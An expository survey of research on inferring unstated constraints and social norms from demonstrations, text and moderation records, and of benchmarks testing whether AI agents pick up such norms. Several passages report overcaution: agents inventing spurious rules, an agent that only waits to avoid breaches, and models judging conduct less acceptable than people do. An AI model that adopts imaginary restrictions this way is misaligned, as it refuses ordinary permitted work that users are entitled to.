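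The program alternates between searching for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint permits and searching for a constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's. Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through walls but was penalised for doing so. A learner trained on demonstrations of one task inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten learners separately and combining their answers didn't work either, but one learner trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

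Recovering a constraint exactly would require far more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues give one sufficient condition, which is to have as many distinct experts as there are combinations of place and action, with each expert going as far as the constraint allows. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 81 places and eight moves, so it would need 648 experts. Kim and colleagues therefore regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, they can guarantee that a learner trained on enough tasks will on average be nearly as safe as the experts, even if it has misplaced parts of the boundary. For an office assistant, this guarantee would cover requests like those in its log but not unusual ones, for which it is most likely to need the boundary.

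### Treating unseen conduct as unlabelled

The early methods worked on grids with a limited number of cells. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended Scobee and Sastry's formula to continuous spaces by training a neural network to represent the constraint. But Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, point out that in practice researchers had used this approach only for flat boundaries, such as a straight wall. They proposed an alternative that does not assume every place on a tempting shortcut is forbidden.

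The method treats everything in the demonstrations as a positive example. A second set of data comes from a simulated actor that earns more reward than the demonstrators, and so has probably broken a constraint somewhere. The individual points on its routes are not labelled, because most of a forbidden shortcut may be acceptable. For example, a courier who cuts across a lawn also uses the pavement at either end.

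The program first learns to tell the demonstrated points from the unlabelled ones, and then corrects for the fact that many unlabelled points are permitted. Suppose 40 per cent of the permitted points in the combined data come from demonstrations. If a point has a 30 per cent chance of having come from a demonstration, its chance of being permitted is 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. A program that treated every unlabelled point as forbidden would have rejected it.

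This calculation assumes that every permitted point is equally likely to have been demonstrated, which means the demonstrators and the simulated actor must behave alike except where something is forbidden. If couriers avoid a muddy but permitted path and the simulated courier does not, the path will look forbidden. The 40 per cent is also hard to know, and Peng and Billard set it by hand in their experiments.

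Peng and Billard found that a network can also forget constraints. Once the simulated actor stops entering a forbidden area, the network stops getting new data about that area and may start to classify it as permitted. To prevent this, their program stores the points it rates most likely to be forbidden and keeps training on them. In simulations it recovered an irregular obstacle, and a pair of walls that cut across a circular route, more accurately than the older neural method, but it had little advantage when there was only one straight wall. It still got parts of the obstacle wrong. Peng and Billard attribute these errors to a fundamental difficulty of learning constraints without prior knowledge, not to a flaw in their algorithm.

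In one experiment from the older work, one method seemed to have learned a constraint better than another. A re-examination showed that both had learned it about equally well. The apparent difference came from the settings used to train the simulated actor, so a program that behaves well in a test has not necessarily learned where the limit is.

### What if the courier likes flowers?

All of these methods rely on knowing what the actor wants. Suppose the courier enjoys walking past the flower bed on the long route, and that this is worth five steps to him. Going round then counts as 7 steps for him and crossing as 8, so seeing him go round once favours a prohibition by only 1.4 to 1. A learner that counts only steps will calculate 56 to 1, and more demonstrations will increase its mistaken confidence. After five walks it will put the odds at about half a billion to one, when the correct figure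 is about 5 to 1.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It sorts demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group wants, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This suits norms quite well, since a norm applies to a whole community even when its members have different tastes. If couriers who like flowers, are in a hurry or avoid the sun all go round the lawn, a prohibition on crossing it becomes more plausible. A taste that everybody shares would still be a problem, because the couriers might all avoid the lawn just to keep their shoes dry.

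*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a known reference controller, a program that specifies how the machine would otherwise behave. It treats a state as unsafe if the controller would have entered it but the expert avoided it. This replaces one assumption with another, since someone still has to supply the right controller.

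### Clumsy couriers and careless ones

The actor must also be fairly good at getting what he wants. If the courier cares only a quarter as much about each step, one walk round the lawn gives odds of 3.7 to 1 instead of 56 to 1. Chou and colleagues handle imperfect actors by assuming a limit on how wasteful they are. If the courier's route might be up to 50 per cent longer than necessary, only routes shorter than 12/1.5, or 8 steps, must be forbidden. His failure to take the 8-step shortcut then proves nothing, because he may have overlooked it. They also tried a softer version, in which a slightly less wasteful route was only probably forbidden, on people steering a simulated car. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

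Kim and colleagues' method held up better when they added noise to the expert's actions. The learner did not recover the exact constraint, but it outperformed the expert and was equally safe. Newer research still often relies on optimality, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

People who sometimes break the norm, for example by cutting across a lawn when it rains, cause the opposite problem. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single crossing among a thousand walks gives the hypothesis "the lawn is forbidden" a probability of zero. They acknowledge that the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

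*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) replaces absolute prohibitions with penalties, so the record can contain breaches and the learner can estimate how much it takes to make people commit them. Its motivating example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. If couriers cross the lawn one time in ten when it would save them four steps, the penalty for crossing must be worth about 6.2 steps to them. But this estimate doesn't show whether they avoid the lawn because people would disapprove or because their shoes would get wet. Hart would say that a rule gives people grounds for criticism, and the figure of 6.2 steps doesn't show whether anybody would criticise a courier for crossing.

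A related difficulty arises when outcomes depend on chance, because an actor may avoid an act that is risky but not forbidden. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the likelihood method to these cases by estimating the actor's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

### Could he have crossed at all?

The learner has to know what the actor could have done. If a low fence surrounds the lawn but isn't on the learner's map, the learner will infer that crossing is prohibited when it was merely impossible. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². One car stays under 100 km/h because of the law and under 4 m/s² because of its engine. A planner for that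 car can treat the two limits alike, but only the speed limit still applies if the learner drives a different car.

Some acts, such as booking every meeting room for a year, take an AI agent far less effort than they take a person. If the agent assumes they are just as easy for people, it will infer a strong prohibition from the fact that nobody does them, when the effort alone could explain it. An agent that correctly estimates the effort for people will learn almost nothing from the record about whether the act is prohibited, so it needs some other way to find out that people would object.

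Even a correctly inferred limit may fit only the actor who was observed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that these methods recover a region containing both the failures themselves and the states from which the actor can no longer avoid failing. A careful driver, for example, avoids hitting a wall and also avoids being one metre from it at high speed. Similarly, people walking excitable dogs may keep two metres away from the lawn. A learner who watched only them would conclude that the path beside the grass was off limits, although someone with an old, slow dog could use it without trouble.

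### Inferring rules from self-restraint

Most of this research is about robots and obstacles. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan applied similar reasoning to norms in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their simulated learner inferred many rules that did not exist. In the simulation, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from another agent's territory and one that requires a cleaner to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty.

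A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible norms and watches the other agents for 300 steps. It assumes they pursue their own interests within norms they all share. For each candidate norm, it calculates how likely their actions would be if that norm were in force, and updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. An agent that walks past a convenient apple in someone else's territory provides the same kind of evidence as the courier at the lawn.

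By the end, the newcomer had found an average of 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. That is roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. When only one norm was in force, only 6 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. It wrongly concluded, for example, that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had ever moved in those conditions.

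Other false rules arose because the program assessed each candidate norm separately. Behaviour that follows a norm applying when the river is over 30 per cent dirty also fits a norm that applies at 40 per cent. Assessing the two together could show that the first explains the behaviour and makes the second unnecessary. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had the program assess them separately because comparing every combination of 68 norms would take far too long.

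The newcomer also missed a real norm. The farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to pay. After 300 steps the newcomer was on average only 40 per cent confident that this obligation existed, because it took the farmer's difficulty in paying as evidence that no payment was due.

In another experiment, three learners with no experienced agents to watch came to agree on a set of norms. Each tried following norms it thought might exist, and the others took its compliance as evidence that they did. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. If AI agents learn from records that other agents helped create, the agents' caution could become a norm in the same way.

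### Permitting only what someone has done

The "maximally conservative" learner in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* classifies acts by whether people have been seen doing them, without inferring what the actor gave up. If everyone observed in a given situation did the same thing, the learner treats that act as obligatory. If people did different things, it treats all of those acts as permitted. It starts from residual prohibition, treating every other act as forbidden unless it receives instructions or evidence to the contrary. It then learns the task by trial and error among the acts that remain.

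They tested this in a simulated supermarket where shoppers can break twelve norms, such as those against shoplifting, blocking the exit and standing too close to others. In the first task, the learner had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had an "obligatory" move for 278 of the 349 squares that mattered. With so few choices left, it completed the task nearly every time from the start and committed no violations, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. In the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt.

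The absence of violations is unsurprising, because the learner could only repeat moves that well-behaved shoppers had made in the same squares. The shoppers were themselves programs, and in the basket task they had learned the norms from negative examples, losing 50 points for each violation. The guarantee against violations also depends on how the learner's situation is described. In this task the description contained only its position, so it could not have learned that a square is acceptable when empty but not when someone is standing right next to it.

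Scheutz and Little recognise that a move that appears obligatory may just be the best one, and a move that appears forbidden may just be a poor one. They also note that what the learner picks up may not transfer to a shop with a different layout, and that if an accident puts the learner on a square it has never seen anyone use, it will have learned no way out. Kim and colleagues make a similar criticism of a method by David Lindner and others, which needs no knowledge of the actor's goal but treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. Because the method replays what experts have done, it may perform very badly on a new task.

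To learn more general rules, Scheutz and Little's program compared two complete shopping trips, looking for locations that both shoppers had visited and noting what had changed from one location to the next. It inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying for what one takes is a real norm, but nobody has to buy anything. Both shoppers had been given a list, so their trips could not show that buying was optional. One example of a customer leaving empty-handed without anyone objecting would have been enough to correct the mistake.

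## Where are breaches written down, and which ones are missing?

People write about shoplifters, queue-jumpers and customers who scream at cashiers, but hardly anyone writes about leaving a shop without buying anything. Someone who watches a shop sees plenty of compliance and almost no breaches, but language models, the programs behind most current AI agents, learn mainly from text. They therefore get many examples of breaches, often with the writer's opinion of them, and have to infer what happens during uneventful visits.

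### Why people write about breaches

Grice (1975), a philosopher of language, argued in *Logic and Conversation* that people expect one another to give as much information as the purpose of a conversation requires, and no more. He called these the maxims of quantity and gave the analogy of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A person describing an office meeting therefore won't mention that nobody sat on the table, because listeners take that for granted.

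When a speaker does mention compliance, listeners look for a reason. Grice imagines someone asking how a friend is doing at his bank job and being told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The answer suggests that the friend might be tempted to steal, or perhaps that his colleagues are treacherous. A written report that somebody complied can therefore be a sign that people expected a breach.

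Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged". "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, so a learner who read these counts as frequencies would conclude that people are late 94 per cent of the time. If people are really late on one occasion in ten, writers are about 138 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. Some of the "was late" count must come from sentences like "it was late", which are about the hour. But a program that extracted claims about people from other texts found 31,168 claims that somebody was late and 14 that somebody was on time.

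Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between the world and descriptions of it *reporting bias*. They attribute it partly to Grice's maxims and partly to people's wish to be interesting. The second cause has little to do with norms. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", though winning breaks no norm, so a learner can't assume that whatever people write about most is forbidden.

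Reporting bias also undermines the size principle, because writers don't pick their examples at random. If no review of the café mentions anyone sitting at table 4 or on the counter, the two omissions look the same, even though sitting at table 4 is too ordinary to mention and nobody has ever sat on the counter.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at what sentences imply without stating. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The same approach should work for norms. "I turned up an hour late and nobody minded" implies the writer expected someone to mind, and "sorry to ring at this hour" implies that late calls need an apology. A booking log contains no such hints. Gordon and Van Durme call this approach a partial remedy and warn that reporting bias may limit how much anyone can learn from text.

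### Confessions, quarrels and advice columns

Some writers describe a breach because they want a verdict on it. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) used such writing to build *Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset of 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources:

| Source | Situations | What people put there |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a forum on the website Reddit | 32,000 | Things they have done and feel uneasy about |
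| r/amitheasshole, another Reddit forum | 30,000 | Quarrels in which they want strangers to say who was wrong |
| ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories | 30,000 | Everyday events |
| *Dear Abby*, a newspaper advice column | 12,000 | Problems they could not settle themselves |

Every source except the stories was chosen for being troublesome. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the confessions often concern morally complex or explicit subjects. The quarrels are probably the most useful for finding a boundary, since people seldom ask strangers to judge conduct that is clearly acceptable or clearly wrong. But a person has to suspect a breach before asking about it, so offences that the offender never noticed will be missing from the forum unless the other party writes in.

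Forbes and colleagues paid crowd workers to read each situation and write one to five rules of thumb, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They then marked features such as how many people would probably agree, how much pressure people feel to comply, and whether the act is legal.

These labels spell out the objection, which the regular's glare in the café doesn't. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", three rules condemn injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend, and a fourth allows wanting revenge. However, the labels record what a crowd worker thought about a sentence, not how anyone present reacted. The workers also had to write rules general enough to cover other situations, so the rules leave out much of the detail about where a limit lies, such as whether running the blender at seven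 is acceptable.

Many situations also have few rules, most of which support a single verdict, according to *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022). Its researchers added rules for the opposite verdict by replacing judgement words with their opposites, so they invented the missing examples instead of observing them. Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and their dataset predates today's language models, but researchers still use it. *Follow the Norm* (2026), for instance, used a language model to expand the dataset's situations into short Reddit posts.

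### What moderators remove

Moderators' decisions record breaches that were actually sanctioned. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) saved Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they collected 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete these along with the offending comment. They also discarded automatic notices and communities with few removals or little English. This left 2.8 million comments from 100 communities.

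A removal shows which comment broke a norm, but not which norm it broke. To work out the norms, the researchers trained a classifier for each community on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. They ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments to predict whether each community's moderators would have removed them, grouped communities with similar predictions, and sorted the comments into topics. Three people then read ten comments from each of the 100 topics and tried to name the norm, which they managed for 68 topics.

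Eight norms applied almost everywhere, including norms against racist abuse and personal attacks. Another 21 were specific to groups of communities and 15 to single communities. Some of these would surprise a newcomer. Moderators in several communities removed comments that only said thank you. Moderators on r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade it.

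The local norms are less certain than the list makes them look, because they rest on classifiers' predictions. The classifiers averaged 71.4 per cent on a measure that combines the share of removed comments they flag with the share of their flags that are correct. Suppose both shares are 71 per cent when removed and surviving comments are equally common. If moderators remove only one comment in twenty, about one flag in nine will be correct. An agent that used such a classifier to check its own posts would be far too cautious. Some of the stranger norms, such as one against excessive hedging, may also be errors.

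The surviving comments are unreliable as positive examples too, since moderators don't read everything. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes a way to estimate what moderators miss. The researchers tuned classifiers to catch about 99 per cent of violations of the general norms, accepting many false alarms, and had people check a sample of the flagged comments.

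*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) made two million of the removed comments available and labelled more than 40,000 by the general norm they broke. A program assigned these labels, so they are weaker evidence than a moderator's explanation. Researchers disagree about whether to use deleted material. Chandrasekharan and colleagues left out comments that their own writers had deleted.

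### Breaches that never reach the page

Reporting bias over-represents only the breaches that happen. Chandrasekharan and colleagues use the term "passive norms" for norms that moderators have never had to enforce because nobody has thought of violating them. If nobody has posted a television spoiler in a community, its classifier may be unable to predict that moderators would remove one. Fiction and hypothetical questions can fill some of these gaps, but only if a writer thinks of the act. For example, few people are likely to have written about whether an assistant may reserve every meeting room in a building for a year.

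Other breaches are written down but later removed. When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces its text with the word "removed". A copy of the site made a week later would contain neither the offence nor the reason for the removal, so a model trained on it would learn from a discussion that looks more compliant than it was.

Local norms leave few written traces. The original collection contained removals from 41,097 communities, but most had fewer than ten. The study analysed only communities with at least 5,000. Written rules only partly make up for this. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) examined 100,000 communities and found that rules depended on the local context and that about half of Reddit's communities had none. A family or an office of thirty people will usually leave even less for a language model to read.

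Some people's constraints are missing from the written record because they write little online and don't explain what everyone around them knows. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences with *HearsayBench*, a set of 400 invented requests for help based on human rights reports from more than 80 regions. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She doesn't mention that Afghanistan bars girls over twelve from secondary school. People who knew the regions recognised the writer's situation in 189 of the 200 requests they checked, so the requests usually contained enough clues for an informed reader.

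All 15 language models were better at recognising the situation than at giving advice the person could act on, and scored 24 per cent lower on average for the advice. The benchmark also rated, from 1 to 5 (safest), whether following the advice could lead to punishment by the person's family, employer or community. No model averaged above 3.07. One of the 15 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored all the answers, including its own, though its scores agreed well with those that people from the regions gave a sample of the answers. The results fit the idea that the models' training text includes too little writing by people in these circumstances, but Iranmanesh and colleagues did not vary that text, so they can't show that this caused the bad advice.

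### What models have learned about everyday norms

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four models' estimates of what people consider appropriate with people's own judgements. The judgements came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, how appropriate it was to do 15 things, such as eating, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. Eriksson and colleagues asked each model five times to estimate the average rating in every society for each of the 150 combinations.

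| Model | Estimated variation between societies, as a share of measured variation | Correlation with the measured differences | Average error in how acceptable acts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

All four models made societies look less than half as different as they are. If people in one country rated an act 1 point above the world average, a model that got the pattern right but compressed differences this much would put them about half a point above it. The models often got the pattern wrong as well. The best model's correlation of 0.33 means that its estimates accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation between societies in a typical case. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between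 0.26 and 0.40.

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation with the survey was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate about acts that people might call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over such acts. We would expect this from reporting bias, since travellers warn one another about kissing in public and seldom mention where people read newspapers. But the study covered only 15 behaviours, and nobody counted how often texts discuss each one.

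Every model also rated conduct as less acceptable than the survey's participants did. This error could come from training text that overrepresents complaints or from later training that makes models cautious. The study did not separate the two.

The samples also limit the comparison, because none was nationally representative and about 70 per cent of participants were students. However, the students' averages were almost the same as those of all participants, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. Asking in the local language removed between 22 and 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, so the models may have some of the missing knowledge that is hard to elicit in English. Even in Arabic, no model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Newer models than these four were already available when the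 paper appeared.

When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its US estimates. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants did. An agent may therefore judge behavior in a Chicago office well but apply much the same standards in Algiers, where there is less reason to apply them.

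### Does filtering remove useful examples?

Companies that train language models commonly filter out abusive text so that the models don't learn to produce it. This also removes examples of what people find unacceptable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model needs such examples. They trained small models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of filtered web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the training data.

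Li and colleagues found that the more 4chan data a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic text. Toxicity also had a more distinct representation in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one trained on none, which should make it easier to suppress. They tried several ways to suppress it, including an instruction to be respectful and *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

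The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, one of the two tests. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Method of suppression | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
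| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering gives the clearest evidence for keeping the bad examples, because it more than halved the toxicity of the model trained on 4chan while barely affecting its loss. Strong steering is less convincing evidence because it also made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the strongly steered clean model. It was much less toxic than that clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other test (14.3 against 13.3).

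The first row of the table is evidence for filtering. If nobody suppresses the toxicity, the model trained on 4chan is more toxic, and the gap was wider on the other test, at 46.1 against 31.2. A developer who publishes a model can't ensure that every user will apply steering. In the steering tests, the benefit of 4chan also shrank above 10 per cent, and the best proportion for a much larger model could be different. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

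The 4chan posts were not labelled as breaches. Most were probably acceptable to readers there, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention a 4chan board as one that may celebrate what other communities consider harmful. The posts helped the model to represent a distinction, but it took people's judgements to establish which side was unacceptable. Developers can also keep the offensive text and label it during training, for instance by putting "This is a toxic post" in front. In Li and colleagues' comparison, such labelling lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.0 without any steering, but made almost no difference on the other test.

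The effect of filtering on a model's knowledge of tacit norms is less clear. Abuse is one of the few things moderators remove almost everywhere, and a model could recognise it perfectly without knowing when a thank-you is unwelcome. The greater loss may be in discussions about bad conduct. When a man describes how he insulted his sister at her wedding and two hundred strangers swear at him for it, the page contains a breach, a sanction and usually several explanations of what he did wrong. A filter that looks for offensive words could easily remove all of this.

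## How well do today's AI agents pick up a norm nobody states?

A language model's training data probably includes many complaints about people who forwarded confidential emails, but nothing about who uses the fourth-floor meeting room on Fridays. An office assistant built on that model has to apply the norms it already knows when the user doesn't mention them, and learn the norms of its own office from what people do and how they react. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, so it makes sense to look at them separately.

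### Familiar norms that the user leaves out

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet expectations that users do not state. In each of its 205 scenarios, an agent operates a simulated iPhone. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier and expect it to remove colleagues' comments about pricing first. The agent can search the phone for relevant information but can't ask the user questions.

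Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone, following a file that specifies what each action does. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's behavior against a list of criteria, usually three to five, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5 per cent. GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7 per cent of the criteria in a scenario, so it often did most of what the user wanted but missed something. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 per cent, less than half as many as GPT-5.

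Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, keeping one only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one got full marks. These figures therefore don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests. The 16 models are also older than the best ones in the studies of unfamiliar norms below.

Many of the unstated requirements are not norms. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one ear. To pass, the agent has to turn on mono sound, centre the left-right balance, and restart the podcast, which stops when the mono setting changes. If the agent leaves mono sound off, each listener may miss part of the sound, but the agent has not broken a rule. The privacy scenarios are closer to norms, and GPT-5.2-pro passed 47.8 per cent of those.

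Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which an agent met some of the criteria but not all. Often the agent had acted without looking for the information it needed, such as a conflicting appointment in the calendar. An agent can therefore break a norm it has learned. For instance, it may have learned not to delete somebody's only copy of a document, but still delete one without checking whether a backup exists.

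### A café with an arbitrary rule

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the other ability with 50 arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in a model's training text. Their program simulates ten public places, including a café, as grids of squares. Depending on the norm, customers must sit in the bottom-left corner, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or leave by the door assigned to their shirt colour.

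The agent under test enters the café as a newcomer and spends 200 steps on errands, such as going to the counter and then leaving. Simple programs control the other customers. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross marks that customer for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal it reaches and loses 20 for each breach. At every step it also writes down its best guess about the norm, which Li and colleagues call its belief.

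They then test the newcomer in new episodes, both in the same café and in an unfamiliar place, without letting it revise its belief. To succeed, it must complete the whole errand without a breach. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm will fail, as will one that never moves. The table gives success rates in the café.

| Newcomer | Norms about where to go | About how or when to move | About queueing | About sharing seats, doors and space | All 50 norms |
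|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

Four smaller open-weight models succeeded at most 3.3 per cent of the time. The leading models could do the errands themselves, and Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. Most of the difficulty lay in finding out what the norm was, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. What the agents learned carried over fairly well to unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time.

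Li and colleagues also trained a conventional program by trial and error, separately for each norm. It reached all its goals in the café when there were no penalties for breaches and collisions. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7 per cent and spent more than half its time waiting. In about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing but wait, which avoided breaches but would make an office assistant useless.

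The 88 per cent success rate for people counts only the best performance on each norm, because the researchers only wanted to show that the task was possible. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every participant had a 41 per cent chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that people are usually better at this than Opus 5.

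### Which evidence did the agents use?

Li and colleagues tracked the agents' progress by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each written belief matched the real norm. Thirty people who checked a sample agreed with about 70 per cent of the ratings. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and losing points for it.

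Agents' beliefs improved most after their own breaches, less after other customers' breaches, and hardly at all after compliant conduct. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol had wrongly concluded by step 40 that nobody may move within six squares of a customer from another group. By step 96 it had seen other customers make 173 such moves without getting a red cross, but it changed its belief only when it got a cross itself.

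Positive examples should correct this kind of error, because the belief was too strict. Every breach in this simulation gets a red cross, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. GPT-5.6 Sol may not have assumed that sanctions were so reliable. But even if it had expected people to let 95 per cent of breaches pass, as they did in Milgram's queues when two confederates stood by passively, the chance of seeing 173 breaches in a row go unpunished would be only about 1 in 7,000. Its memory covered only the last ten steps in full, but with roughly three of the 173 moves per step, it would usually have had about thirty counterexamples available.

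The agents may have learned more from their own breaches than from other people's partly because of how the test presented them. When an agent broke the norm, it received a written notice in the prompt and a record of the penalty in its memory. Another customer's breach appeared as a red cross in the picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own breaches for that reason alone. The human participants saw the same café, and most said they had relied either on watching others or equally on that and their own mistakes.

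The final beliefs also contained many norms that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent repeated its instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added that customers must keep clear of the doorways and leave by a particular route. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation inferred imaginary norms in much the same way. Such norms lower an agent's success rate only if they stop it from finishing within 100 steps. An office assistant with the same tendency would follow the real norms but also refuse to book rooms that anyone may use.

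Li and colleagues made breaches much easier to observe than they are in most communities. One of the other customers always ignored the norm, so every learning episode included a violator, and the red cross appeared at once. The 55.3 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well Opus 5 would do if all the other customers complied. The small effect of compliant conduct on its beliefs suggests that it would do worse, unless it made up for the missing breaches by committing more of its own.

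### Does training help?

Li and colleagues tried to teach these skills to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms with four exercises. They then tested it on the other 17. The last column of the table gives its success rate at acquiring those 17 norms in the café, which was zero before any training.

| Exercise | Score on the exercise before training | Score after training | Success with new norms in the café |
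|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move that leads to the goal | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another customer's move is a breach | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge other customers' moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved at every exercise but gained little in the café. After learning to judge other customers, it could tell breaches from permitted moves four times out of five, yet it still never completed an errand without a breach. The comparison is a little unfair to the judging exercise, because the model had practised on records of successful runs before every exercise except that one.

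Training a model both to choose moves and to make judgements gave the best result. It succeeded in seven of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent), compared with one of 51 (2.0 per cent) for a model that had the same preparation but was trained only to choose moves. The episodes covered 17 norms, with three episodes for each. Even after the combined training, the model's beliefs hardly changed in response to what other customers did. Whether the same exercises would do more for a much larger model is an open question.

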